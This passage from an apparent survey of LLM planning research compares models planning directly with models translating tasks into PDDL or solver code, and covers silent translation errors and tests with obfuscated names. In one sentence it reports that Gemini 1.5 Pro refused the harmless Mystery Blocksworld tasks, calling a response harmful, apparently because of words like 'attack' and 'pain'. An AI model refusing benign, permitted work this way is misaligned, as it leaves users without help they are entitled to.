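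Huang and Zhang used a more lenient test, counting a translation as correct if the resulting plan worked in the real task. When the Blocksworld descriptions spelled out every fact, the planner found plans for 64 of GPT-4o's 100 pairs of files, and 60 of those plans worked. The rate of silent errors therefore depends heavily on the descriptions and on how researchers define a correct translation.

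GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better on Planetarium. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey, still names semantic correctness as the main challenge for generated PDDL, but it cites Planetarium scores of 24.8% to 34.2%, and the lower score is GPT-4o's old result. More recent evidence comes from ALPSBench, where GPT-5-mini reproduced the rules of at most 5 of 16 domains.

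In other domains, most faults are easy to notice. Before fine-tuning, the four models in Jiang and colleagues' study wrote problem files that parsed 70% to 85% of the time, but the planner found a plan for at most 37.5% of those that parsed. Many of their domains involve networks or limited resources, where one missing connection can make the goal unreachable. The models were also small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

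### The same pattern outside PDDL

Translation into other formal languages also produces some errors that programs detect and others that they miss. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on tasks such as scheduling a meeting or planning a trip with fixed dates. The models wrote either a Python program or code for Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. If the program crashed or found no solution, the model received the resulting message and could revise its code up to five times.

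Revision removed most crashes and most cases without a solution. It couldn't correct a program that returned a wrong plan, because nothing triggered a revision. PDDLCoder had the same problem without its critic.

In a manual review of 80 semantic errors, half from Qwen3 and half from GPT-5, most came from constraints that the model had included but stated wrongly. These accounted for 95% of Qwen3's errors. One program treated a start time as an end time, and another set a meeting time to 9:16 instead of 9:18. Missing constraints were much less common. Checking only that every requirement appears in the program would therefore miss most of these errors. Someone would also have to compare the values with the request.

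The choice of formal language also affects how many chances the model has to make an error. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) compares direct planning with translation into two languages, on tasks such as cooking, where several steps can run at once. PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL that can represent time, requires the model to write predicates, effects and goal facts that fit together. As tasks grew, errors in these parts compounded. When a link between them was missing, the planner could often still find a plan, but that plan might skip steps the recipe required. With CP-SAT, a constraint solver, errors were rare and mostly involved the duration of a single step.

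### What the planner's guarantee covers

The planner's guarantee holds only if the files are faithful, which neither the planner nor VAL can check. The same applies when VAL serves as the critic in generate-and-test. Kambhampati and colleagues say that an accepted plan is correct according to VAL's model, meaning the PDDL it uses. VAL will accept faulty plans if that PDDL is too permissive, and will reject good ones until the loop runs out of attempts if it is too strict.

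In the ACPBench experiment, Qwen3.5 27B wrote programs to list the possible states. The list was correct for 325 of the 1,040 questions, and so were all 325 answers based on it. Most failures came from programs that described the task wrongly or listed the states incorrectly. Such errors affected 68 of the 130 questions about reachable facts.

Other software between the model and the user can also introduce errors. One test in the study of cooking and similar tasks bypassed the language model and used a correct description of each task's structure. The route through PDDL2.1 solved only 83.9% of tasks, because of failures in converting the description and extracting the plan, while the route through CP-SAT solved all of them.

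All tasks in a domain share one domain file, so a mistake in it can make them fail together. Suppose a system has to solve 100 tasks in one domain. If each problem file independently has a 5% chance of a serious fault, about five tasks will fail. If instead only the domain file can have such a fault, also with a 5% chance, usually no task will fail, but one time in twenty all 100 may.

A faulty rule can also go unnoticed for a long time. In Ring and Peg, leaving out the rule that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another does no harm as long as the rings it needs are on top, so a few successful plans don't show that a domain file is correct. But an expert who checks the file once protects every later task.

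### An illustrative calculation

A simple model helps to compare the methods. The numbers are invented, and the model ignores differences between tasks. Let p be the chance that a plan written by the language model works. Let t be the chance that the files are faithful, and s the chance that the planner finishes its search in time if they are. Direct planning then succeeds with probability p and translation with probability

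t · s

For k independent attempts with a perfect verifier, the formula from the previous section gives

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.6 and k = 3, this is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. But the verifier also needs a faithful description of the task. If the description is faithful 90% of the time, and success counts only in those cases, the result is 0.9 × 0.936, or about 0.84. More attempts can't raise it above 0.9. A fourth attempt would raise it to 0.877, while making the description faithful 95% of the time would raise it to 0.889.

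The table separates failures by whether the user finds out. For translation, it assumes t = 0.9 and s = 0.95. The last column gives upper limits, because some unfaithful files lead to a rejected plan or no plan.

| Method | Plan works | Noticed failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planning, no verifier | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Three attempts, perfect verifier | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Three attempts, verifier faithful 90% of the time | 0.842 | at least 0.058 | up to 0.10 |
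| Translation | 0.855 | at least 0.045 | up to 0.10 |

If the verifier is VAL, it needs the same two PDDL files as a planner, so the chance that the files are faithful is the same for both methods and cancels out of the comparison. The planner then does better if it is more likely to finish its search than the language model is to find a valid plan in k attempts. With the numbers above, it would have to finish more than 93.6% of its searches. This is easy for small Blocksworld tasks but not for the competition tasks, where LAMA solved 204 of 360, or 57%.

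### Where independence fails

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In the extreme case, a model with p = 0.6 would solve the same 60% of tasks on every attempt, so three attempts would be no better than one.

The earlier results for GPT-4 are well below what they would be if its attempts were independent. In the experiment by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 40% of Blocksworld tasks with one attempt and 68% with 15, whereas 15 independent attempts would have solved more than 99.9%. With VAL's feedback, GPT-4 went from 34.3% to 82% within 15 rounds, but independent attempts without feedback should have reached 99.8%. When the researchers disguised the names in Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 4.3% of tasks with one attempt and about 10% with feedback,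 whereas 15 independent attempts would have solved about 48%.

Multiplying the averages t and s, by contrast, gives a figure that is somewhat too low, because faithful files and successful searches tend to occur on the same small tasks. Large tasks require longer files, in which the model makes more mistakes, and they also take longer to search.

Independence fails most seriously when one language model writes both the plan and the PDDL that the verifier uses. A model that fails to account for the rule that an arm can't take the lower of two rings may break the rule in its plan and also omit it from the domain file. VAL would then accept the plan. Allowing more attempts wouldn't help, because the loop stops at the first plan that VAL accepts.

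## Tests with obfuscated names

Researchers test how much a language model relies on the meaning of names by replacing the names in a planning domain without changing its structure. When they did this to Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved few tasks, even with feedback from VAL.

### How the names change

PlanBench has included tests with obfuscated names since its early versions. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that words like "block", "truck" and "pick up" connect a task to everyday knowledge from a model's training text. A model trained on a lot of text about stacking things might produce a sensible plan without using the rules in the prompt. PlanBench therefore offers two kinds of obfuscated domain, one with unrelated English words and one with random strings of letters and digits.

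The version with English words is called Mystery Blocksworld. Huang and Zhang print its domain file alongside the ordinary one. Here is the action for lifting a block off the table, in both versions:

| | Ordinary names | Mystery names |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pickup | attack |
| Has to be true first | clear, on-table, arm-empty | province, planet, harmony |
| Becomes true | holding | pain |
| Becomes false | clear, on-table, arm-empty | province, planet, harmony |

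The other three actions become "succumb" (putdown), "overcome" (stack) and "feast" (unstack), and "on" becomes "craves". In this vocabulary, the goal of P1 is that b3 craves b5, b1 craves b2 and b4 craves b1. The plan starts with "feast b5 from b3", followed by "succumb b5".

A planner uses names only as labels. It checks whether the facts an action requires are in the current state, and a consistent renaming changes the required facts and the state in the same way. The two versions of P1 therefore have the same states and plans apart from the names, and the relaxed task that a planner uses for its estimate still takes eight actions. Valmeekam and colleagues ran Fast Downward on the 600 PlanBench tasks, and it solved all of them whether the names were ordinary names, Mystery names or random strings.

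A language model that worked only from the stated rules would score the same with the original and obfuscated names. If its score drops, the original names must have helped it. The model may have remembered plans for stacking blocks, or the names may have made the rules easier to follow, and the drop alone doesn't show which. People would presumably also plan more slowly if the rules described provinces and cravings instead of blocks, but that wouldn't mean they can't plan.

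### From GPT-4 to o1

The table shows how many of the 600 Blocksworld tasks each of five models solved without a worked example, according to the two 2024 studies of o1 by Valmeekam and colleagues.

| Model | Ordinary names | Mystery words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | – |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

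A worked example helped the older models a little on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 then solved 26 tasks (4.3%), the highest score of any model without a reasoning trace. A good score on the ordinary tasks didn't predict a good one here, since LLaMA 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus were both well ahead of GPT-4 with ordinary names. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because it refused to answer, saying that a response would be harmful. The mentions of attacks and pain in the tasks probably triggered the refusal.

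Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a list matching each Mystery word to its Blocksworld word. Language models translate well, so GPT-4 could in principle have translated the task into ordinary Blocksworld, solved it about a third of the time, and translated the plan back. Its score rose only to 10%, so it mostly failed to combine these steps.

o1-preview changed the picture in September 2024. It solved 52.8% of the Mystery tasks, though this was still far fewer than with ordinary names. A worked example, which had helped the older models, lowered its score to 247 tasks.

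The Mystery vocabulary had been public for some time, so o1-preview might have seen it in training. To rule this out, the researchers generated a new version with random strings as names, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of the tasks. But they also changed the prompt from an English description of the task to the complete PDDL files. Because both the names and the format changed, the 15-point difference between the two scores isn't good evidence that o1-preview had memorised the Mystery words. The result does show that o1-preview could solve more than a third of the tasks with names it can't have seen before, while earlier models had solved none.

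o1-preview solved 94% of 200 Logistics tasks with ordinary names and 52% when random strings replaced them. It also became worse at recognising unsolvable tasks. With random strings, it correctly labelled 16 of 100 unsolvable Blocksworld tasks, down from 27, and wrote full plans for 79. It also declared 11.5% of the solvable tasks unsolvable, which it never did with ordinary names.

### Competition tasks with random strings

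Corrêa and colleagues repeated the test on their 360 competition tasks, replacing every action, predicate and object name in all eight domains with a random string. The original and obfuscated tasks were both written in PDDL, so the format stayed the same this time.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
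| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

These figures come from the 2026 revision, which is why Gemini 2.5 Pro has 161 tasks here and 155 in the earlier table.

With random strings as names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly fewer tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which solved 234, but more than DecStar and LAMA. GPT-5 matched LAMA with ordinary names but solved 52 fewer tasks than LAMA with random strings. In this test, Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore rivalled good planners with both kinds of names, while GPT-5 did so only when the names were informative.

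Small changes in the table may be chance, because each model had one attempt per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 Spanner tasks with ordinary names and 41 with random strings, and it is hard to see how meaningless names could help. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 tasks, and chance could explain part of that loss. The losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are much too large to be explained by chance, and every model lost tasks overall.

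### When a model recognises the disguised domain

Replacing the names in a planning domain leaves its structure intact. A domain in which an agent pushes objects around a grid is recognisable as Sokoban, whatever its predicates are called. A model that recognises it can draw on anything it has read about Sokoban, so the test no longer measures planning from the rules alone.

Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning traces of Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never identified the other four. If its score held up because it recognised domains, it should have lost far more tasks in the four it didn't identify. The table shows the number of tasks solved before and after renaming, grouped by whether Gemini identified the domain. The other two models may have recognised different domains.

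| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Floortile | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Sokoban | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Transport | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |
| **Identified by Gemini** | 104 → 97 | 73 → 43 | 50 → 12 |
| Childsnack | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
| Miconic | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
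| Spanner | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
| **Not identified by Gemini** | 141 → 134 | 132 → 109 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven tasks in the domains it identified and seven in those it didn't. The totals match partly by chance, because it gained four tasks in Transport, which it identified. Without Transport, it lost 11 of 74 tasks in the identified domains, a larger share than in the others. Either way, the results show no sign that recognizing a domain protected its score. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the model's ability isn't just a matter of remembering domains, and their data support this, though a model may use a half-remembered method without naming the domain in its trace.

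GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, by contrast, both lost a much larger share of their tasks in the first group, 41% against 17% for GPT-5 and 76% against 24% for DeepSeek R1. One possible reason is that these domains are well known, and the two models had learned methods for them that they failed to connect with the renamed versions. Another is that names carry more information in some domains than in others. Files for grid domains such as Sokoban and Floortile often name each square after its row and column, which makes it easy to see which squares are neighbours. After renaming, a model has to work out the layout from hundreds of separate facts. In Spanner, however, the rule of picking up every spanner on the way is fairly easy to find from the action definitions alone.

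### Longer traces

Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks than on the ordinary ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. It might have found valid plans in some of those cases with a higher limit, so part of its drop in performance could come from the limit rather than from an inability to plan without meaningful names.

OpenAI hides o1-preview's traces, but its response times also rose when names were obfuscated. It took 40 seconds on average for an ordinary Blocksworld task, 83 for a Mystery task and 111 for one with random strings. In Logistics, its average rose from 84 to 167 seconds. Despite the extra time, it scored lower than on the ordinary tasks in both domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro used extra tokens and scored close to its ordinary level, though its traces can't show how it would have done without them.

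### Changing only some of the names

All the tests described so far changed every name at once. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) instead replaced a growing share of the predicate and action names with meaningless tokens, using the same 40 Blocksworld tasks at every level. The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight, non-reasoning model from Alibaba. It was instructed to think step by step and could use at most 2,048 tokens for each answer.

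| Share of names replaced | Valid plans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% (27 of 40) | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% (25) | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% (19) | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% (15) | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% (16) | 26.3–55.4% |

Qwen failed more often because it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold. Some of these failures may have been errors in copying names rather than in planning, because any action name that wasn't in the renamed domain counted as a failure. Qwen never refused to answer or declared a task unsolvable.

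The researchers say that with 40 tasks, the differences between neighbouring levels are too small to interpret. The overall drop of 11 tasks is more convincing. The confidence intervals for the first and last levels overlap slightly, but they are calculated as if the levels were separate samples. Since the tasks were identical, a better test compares how many went from solved to unsolved with how many went the other way. If few went the other way, a drop of 11 would be hard to explain by chance.

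A second experiment in the same paper, which compared four models and also used 40 tasks per domain, gives more reason for caution. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30.0% of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35.0% of Mystery tasks, so its score didn't drop with renamed symbols. In the first experiment it had solved 67.5% with ordinary names and 40.0% with renamed symbols, so the two sets of results differ mainly on ordinary names. The second experiment isn't a direct comparison, because the tasks for the two domains were generated separately. Debnath and colleagues leave Qwen's pattern there as an open question. Two smaller models did worse on Mystery, with Qwen 2.5-14B falling from 40.0% to zero and Gemma 2 9B from 40.0% to 27.5%.

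It's also unclear which version of Blocksworld the study used. The paper introduces the domain with three blocks on a table and the goal of having block a on block b, and gives the shortest plan as one action, stacking a on b. Standard Blocksworld needs two, because the arm has to pick up block a first. The example may be a mistake, since the renamed domain in the paper's sample prompt does have a separate action for picking up a block, but the paper doesn't print the ordinary domain file. If it isn't a mistake, the ordinary tasks need about half as many actions as the standard ones, and the 67.5% can't be compared with PlanBench scores. The comparison between the five levels should hold either way, because they all start from the same domain.

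The result therefore applies to one older model and to short plans. Each of the study's Blocksworld tasks could be solved in ten actions or fewer, and about one in eight of the tasks in the pool started with the goal already true. Partial renaming might have a quite different effect on a reasoning model that can generate a long trace.

### Writing PDDL with unfamiliar names

A language model that only has to translate needs to put a word like "province" in the right place in the file, but it doesn't need to know what the word means. Huang and Zhang tested this on 100 Mystery tasks, with the models writing both PDDL files. The table gives the number of tasks for which the resulting plan was valid.

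| Model | Writes the plan | Writes PDDL for a planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21 | 54 |
| o3-mini | 74 | 95 |

GPT-4o's results show the difference between the two approaches most clearly. It failed every task when it planned directly, but in 70 cases it translated the rules, initial state and goal into PDDL well enough for a planner to find a valid plan. An inability to read the description therefore doesn't explain its failure to plan directly.

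Huang and Zhang conclude that translation is robust to renaming among models that can write PDDL at all. The results for o3-mini fit this conclusion, with correct files for 94 ordinary tasks and 95 Mystery tasks. GPT-4o roughly fits, dropping from 89 to 70, and DeepSeek R1 fits less well, dropping from 84 to 54. GPT-4o-mini, which they count among the models that can't formalise, dropped from 59 to 5. The ordinary and Mystery sets contained different tasks, so none of these pairs is an exact before-and-after comparison.

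A bigger problem is that the descriptions nearly spell out the answer. For each action, the English text lists which facts need to be true beforehand, which become true and which become false, in the same order as a PDDL file. For "attack", it lists province, planet and harmony as the facts that need to be true. The model mostly has to add brackets and variables. The problem description is just as explicit, and in a sample of 20 failed Mystery tasks, GPT-4o made no errors in the problem file. Sixteen of the 20 had errors in the domain file, where the model has to keep track of which of two objects each fact is about.

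People don't describe tasks in this way. With natural descriptions of ordinary Blocksworld, which take some facts for granted, GPT-4o's score fell from 89 to 60. Mystery Blocksworld could hardly be described naturally, since nobody can take for granted what happens when one object craves another. The 70 correct translations show that GPT-4o can handle unfamiliar words when the rules are complete. They are little evidence of how it would handle a user's incomplete description of an unfamiliar domain, where familiar names would help a model fill the gaps.

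The Gemma models did better with Mystery names than with ordinary ones. Given the same kind of description, Gemma 2 9B wrote correct PDDL for 10 tasks with ordinary names and 99 with Mystery names. Gemma 2 27B went from 80 to 98. Huang and Zhang call this surprising and offer no explanation. One possibility is that familiar names led the models to write a Blocksworld file from memory, with mistakes, while with Mystery names they could only copy the description. The planner found a plan for 61 of Gemma 2 9B's tasks with ordinary names, but only 10 of those plans worked, so the model's files often described the wrong rules.

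The size of the jump may also be misleading. All 100 tasks in each version came with the same description of the domain, so a model that tends to misread one sentence of it will get nearly all the tasks wrong. A single recurring mistake could therefore explain the difference between a score of 10 and a score of 99, or GPT-4o-mini's drop from 59 to 5.

### What the drops could mean

When names were obfuscated, GPT-4 and the models of its generation failed even on tasks with three blocks, and more time to think didn't help. Researchers who see language models as pattern matchers read this as confirmation. If a model retrieves approximate plans that go with familiar words, as Kambhampati and colleagues argue, it has nothing to retrieve once the words are gone. Newer models don't fail this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 newly generated tasks with random names, some far larger than anything in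 PlanBench. One could reply that it retrieves methods by structure instead of by name, but then it should have done noticeably worse after renaming in the four domains it never identified.

A weaker claim is that models do reason from the rules but rely on names to make this easier. The word "clear" suggests that nothing is on top of a block, which saves a model from deriving this from four action definitions. If so, a model should solve fewer tasks after renaming, but still some, and the number should fall as the share of names replaced grows. That matches GPT-5, which solved a quarter fewer tasks, and, with the reservations above, the decline in Qwen's scores. Misleading words should also do more harm than random strings, because they suggest something false. o1-preview instead solved more tasks in the Mystery version (317) than with random strings (224), but the change of prompt makes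 this hard to interpret. English words are also easier to tell apart than random strings, which may outweigh the harm from their meanings.

The drop could also occur because random strings take more tokens to write and are easier to mix up, which makes each step of a long trace longer and more error-prone. If so, traces should be longer, as they were with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lost tasks should mostly be large ones, and a higher token limit should recover many of them. If names instead supply knowledge that the model can't work out for itself, a higher limit won't help much, but a key like the one GPT-4 received should. Giving a current reasoning model the key in one run and a higher limit in another, on the same obfuscated tasks, would distinguish the two explanations. GPT-4's 10% with the key doesn't show how much a key would help such a model, because GPT-4 had no long trace in which to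 translate the task, solve it and translate the plan back.

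## The same tasks solved directly and by translation

Researchers can test whether a language model should plan or translate by giving it the same tasks twice, asking first for a plan and then for a formal description of each task. Such tests have produced conflicting results, partly because the two conditions often differ in more than the method.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair test uses the same model, task description, number of attempts and checker for both methods.

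What a test can show depends on how the task is described to the model. If the model receives finished PDDL files, as in the competition tests of Corrêa and colleagues, a planner could use them immediately, so the test compares the model with the planner and provides no evidence about translation. If the model receives only English, it has to interpret the text whichever method it uses. LLM+P falls between these cases because its planner used a domain file written by a person, while GPT-4 planned directly from an English description. The translation method therefore had a more exact account of the rules.

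The checker has to test plans against the true task, since VAL can't detect a faulty translation when it reads the translator's own files.

Equal attempts are harder to arrange, because translation produces its own error signals. The system can try again when a program crashes or the classical planner finds no plan, whereas a language model that plans directly, without a verifier, gets no such signal when its plan fails. Letting the translator retry therefore reflects how people would use it. But a direct planner could also use extra calls, for instance to criticise its own plan, and most studies don't give it any. Allowing only the translator to retry favours translation, so a finding that translation does worse is more convincing than a finding that it does better.

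Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue that research on planning with language models keeps repeating mistakes that planning researchers learned to avoid over six decades. Their position poster for the machine learning conference ICML, *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, follows a 2025 paper of the same name and sets out wider rules. They note that a task with several steps isn't automatically a planning problem, so a study should define its states, actions, goals and solutions. The methods being compared should solve the same computational problem, offer the same guarantees and have identical resources, and an independent, sound validator should check every answer. Studies should also report time, memory, model calls, retries and repairs, because a success rate alone doesn't show how much work it took.

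With public benchmarks, a model may also have seen the tasks in training, and a random split can put nearly identical tasks in both the training and the test set. Katz and colleagues recommend using a generator to create new tasks, whose size researchers can increase step by step.

### Whole PDDL files from English

The study by Huang and Zhang meets most of these conditions. It has 100 tasks with English descriptions for each of several domains, and the model gets the same descriptions whether it plans or translates. When translating, the model has to write both PDDL files from the description and the names and arguments of the actions. Each method gets one attempt without repair, and VAL checks every plan against the true files.

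The descriptions come in three versions. The explicit version lists the facts that each action needs, adds and removes, almost as PDDL does. An intermediate version uses ordinary sentences but still states each condition, for example that a block can be picked up only if it is clear. The natural version describes the task as a person might: the arm moves one block at a time and can take only the top block of a stack.

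The table shows how many of the 100 Blocksworld tasks each model solved. The first number in each cell is for translation and the second for direct planning.

| Model | Natural | Intermediate | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 / 7 | 5 / 7 | 59 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 60 / 33 | 67 / 35 | 89 / 29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 / 13 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81 / 91 | 75 / 85 | 84 / 86 |
| o3-mini | 68 / 87 | 70 / 87 | 94 / 96 |
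| o1-preview | 91 / 82 | – | – |

Huang and Zhang's most prominent result is that GPT-4o solved 60 tasks by translation and 33 directly. Their text attributes these figures to the explicit descriptions, but their detailed results list them under the natural ones. The detailed results are more likely to be right, because they fit the paper's finding that natural wording makes translation harder. If so, the 64 solvable and 60 correct pairs of files mentioned in the section on errors also belong to the natural descriptions. With explicit descriptions the gap was wider, with 89 tasks solved by translation and 29 directly.

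For every version of the task descriptions in this simple domain, two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, did better by planning directly than by translation, although the gap for explicit descriptions was only two tasks. A third, o1-preview, did better by translation on the only description version compared for that model.

Natural wording hurt translation much more than it hurt direct planning. When the task descriptions went from explicit to natural wording, o3-mini solved 26 fewer tasks by translation and nine fewer directly. GPT-4o solved 29 fewer by translation and four more directly. A likely reason is that a translator has to write down even the facts that natural descriptions leave out, whereas a direct planner can act on common knowledge without stating it. DeepSeek R1 was an exception, solving only three fewer tasks by translation.

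### Logistics and Barman

Logistics has more kinds of objects than Blocksworld, and its actions have more arguments. In Logistics, the two reasoning models did better by translating the tasks for a classical planner than by solving them directly, as long as the descriptions stated every condition.

| Model | Natural | Intermediate | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 / 1 | 13 / 0 | 13 / 0 |
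| DeepSeek R1 | 9 / 12 | 73 / 22 | 64 / 22 |
| o3-mini | 7 / 14 | 39 / 21 | 47 / 21 |

Huang and Zhang write that DeepSeek R1 does better on complex tasks when it plans directly. In Logistics, however, it solved more tasks directly only when given the natural descriptions, and the difference was only three tasks. With the other two versions of the descriptions, it solved about three times as many tasks by translation as by planning directly.

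The formula t · s from the section on errors helps explain why the same model does better with different methods in different domains. On small tasks the planner almost always finishes in time, so translation does better roughly when the model is more likely to write faithful files than a working plan. With explicit descriptions, o3-mini's translations led to a working plan in 94% of Blocksworld tasks and 47% of Logistics tasks. Its direct score fell much further between the two domains, from 96% to 21%.

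Translation failed almost completely in Barman, a domain with 13 predicates and 12 actions. Huang and Zhang used only explicit descriptions for it. DeepSeek R1 solved two of 100 tasks by translation, and no other model solved any. DeepSeek R1 solved 22 tasks directly, o3-mini 19 and Llama 3.1 70B 15.

GPT-4 had no such trouble with Barman in LLM+P, where the planner solved all 20 tasks from its problem files. The tasks were different, but the results probably differ mainly because a person had written the domain file for LLM+P. A model that has to define all 12 actions itself has many chances to get a rule wrong. As in Mystery Blocksworld, all 100 tasks shared one description of the rules, so a single recurring mistake could make most of them fail.

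The direct planners also had extra help from their prompt, which used an example to show what the output should look like. The Barman example lists fourteen actions that mix a cocktail from two ingredients and pour it into a glass. A model could copy these actions and change the names. Huang and Zhang read several of DeepSeek R1's traces and noticed that the model turned to the example when it got stuck. They suspect this raised its direct scores in the harder domains.

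Changing the translation prompt gave mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B's score on explicit Blocksworld rose from zero to 45 when it received a partly completed PDDL template. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from getting the form of the PDDL wrong. GPT-4o's score on the natural version fell from 60 to 48 when it received the same kind of help.

### Scheduling, travel and logic puzzles

The best-known result against translation comes from constraint satisfaction problems rather than classical planning. In these problems, the solver chooses a value for each of several unknowns, such as the start of a meeting, so that every condition holds. Amonkar and colleagues tested four kinds: finding a free time in several calendars, planning a trip through several cities, meeting friends around a city, and solving logic grid puzzles. Describing these tasks doesn't require actions with preconditions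 and effects, although meeting friends is close to planning because the order of the visits matters.

The researchers tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 32B) and two non-reasoning models (DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 32B) on 100 tasks of each kind. Each model answered each task directly and also translated it into Python or Z3 code. An answer counted as correct if it satisfied all the conditions, except in the logic puzzles, where it had to match the one correct solution.

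Translation did worse than direct solving in most of the 24 pairings of a model with a kind of task. The paper's abstract puts the number at 15, but its text reports 12 of the 16 pairings with reasoning models and four of the eight with other models, for a total of 16. Either way, translation did worse mainly with reasoning models. Qwen2.5, the weakest model, did better as a translator.

The conditions favoured translation, if anything, because a translator could revise its program up to five times while a direct solver had one attempt. Translation still did consistently worse on trip planning. But both Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 did better by translation on the meeting-friends task, so the result varies even within this family of tasks.

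Amonkar and colleagues also expected translation to cope better with large tasks. If a task has n unknowns with d possible values each, there are

dⁿ

ways to fill them in, but the description grows only about as fast as n + d. Ten unknowns with ten values each give ten billion combinations, yet a program can list the unknowns and values in a few lines. A translator that leaves the search to a solver should therefore suffer much less from size.

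Translation suffered about as much as direct solving when tasks had more constraints. The researchers compared the fifth of tasks with the most constraints to the fifth with the fewest, using Python and revisions, the stronger form of translation. In 10 of 12 pairings of a model and a kind of task, the score on the most constrained fifth was less than half the score on the least constrained.

One reason could be that a translation has to get every constraint right. If a model states each constraint correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all m of them right with probability

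qᵐ

If a model has a 98% chance of stating each constraint correctly, independently of the others, its chance of getting them all right is 82% with ten constraints and 45% with forty. These numbers are made up for illustration, but wrongly stated constraints were the main fault in the programs the researchers examined. A Python program also has to include the search, which Z3 provides, but Python still did better than Z3 in 15 of the 24 pairings. Models see far more ordinary Python than Z3 code in training, which may matter more than having a ready-made solver.

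### A pipeline with repair

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give much stronger evidence for translation in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. In their system, a language model turns an English description into a structured summary and then into both PDDL files, and a planner searches for a plan. The model then uses the messages from the planner and the validator to choose a specialised prompt for the next repair, such as one for fixing syntax or one for finding missing constraints. It can also write a new prompt to suit the problem. After at most four rounds, the model turns the plan back into English.

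The revised paper compares this pipeline with the same model answering directly. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs of 50 tasks. The first four rows come from PlanBench and the last three from Google's Natural Plan benchmark, which Amonkar and colleagues also used. In Depots, trucks carry crates between places where hoists stack them.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 directly | GPT-5.4 with pipeline | Gemini 3 Flash directly | Gemini 3 Flash with pipeline |
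|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Obfuscated Logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendars | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting friends | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

On the PlanBench tasks, the pipeline raised GPT-5.4's average from 28% to 97.5%. Gemini 3 Flash scored just under 98% with or without it. The smaller GPT-5-mini rose from 76.6% to 91.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 74.7% to 89.7%, a gain of 15 points each.

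GPT-5.4's direct score is surprisingly low. The model is newer than GPT-5-mini and belongs to a more capable line, yet it solved little more than a third as many tasks, possibly because it answered with little or no reasoning. If so, the table compares the pipeline with a weakened direct planner. The gain for GPT-5-mini is probably a better measure of how much the pipeline helps a small reasoning model.

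The trip planning scores depend more on the wording of the tasks than on planning. The reference answers count a day of travel as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure, and GPT-5.4 probably did too, since it failed nearly every task whichever method it used. A planner can't correct this, because it solves the task as the model translated it.

On harder tasks, the pipeline helped models that planned poorly on their own and sometimes harmed those that planned well. It raised GPT-5-mini's score from 26% to 68.7% in Floortile and from zero to 34% in Childsnack. On Sokoban levels with corridors 90 to 100 squares long, GPT-5's score rose from 34% to 40%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68%.

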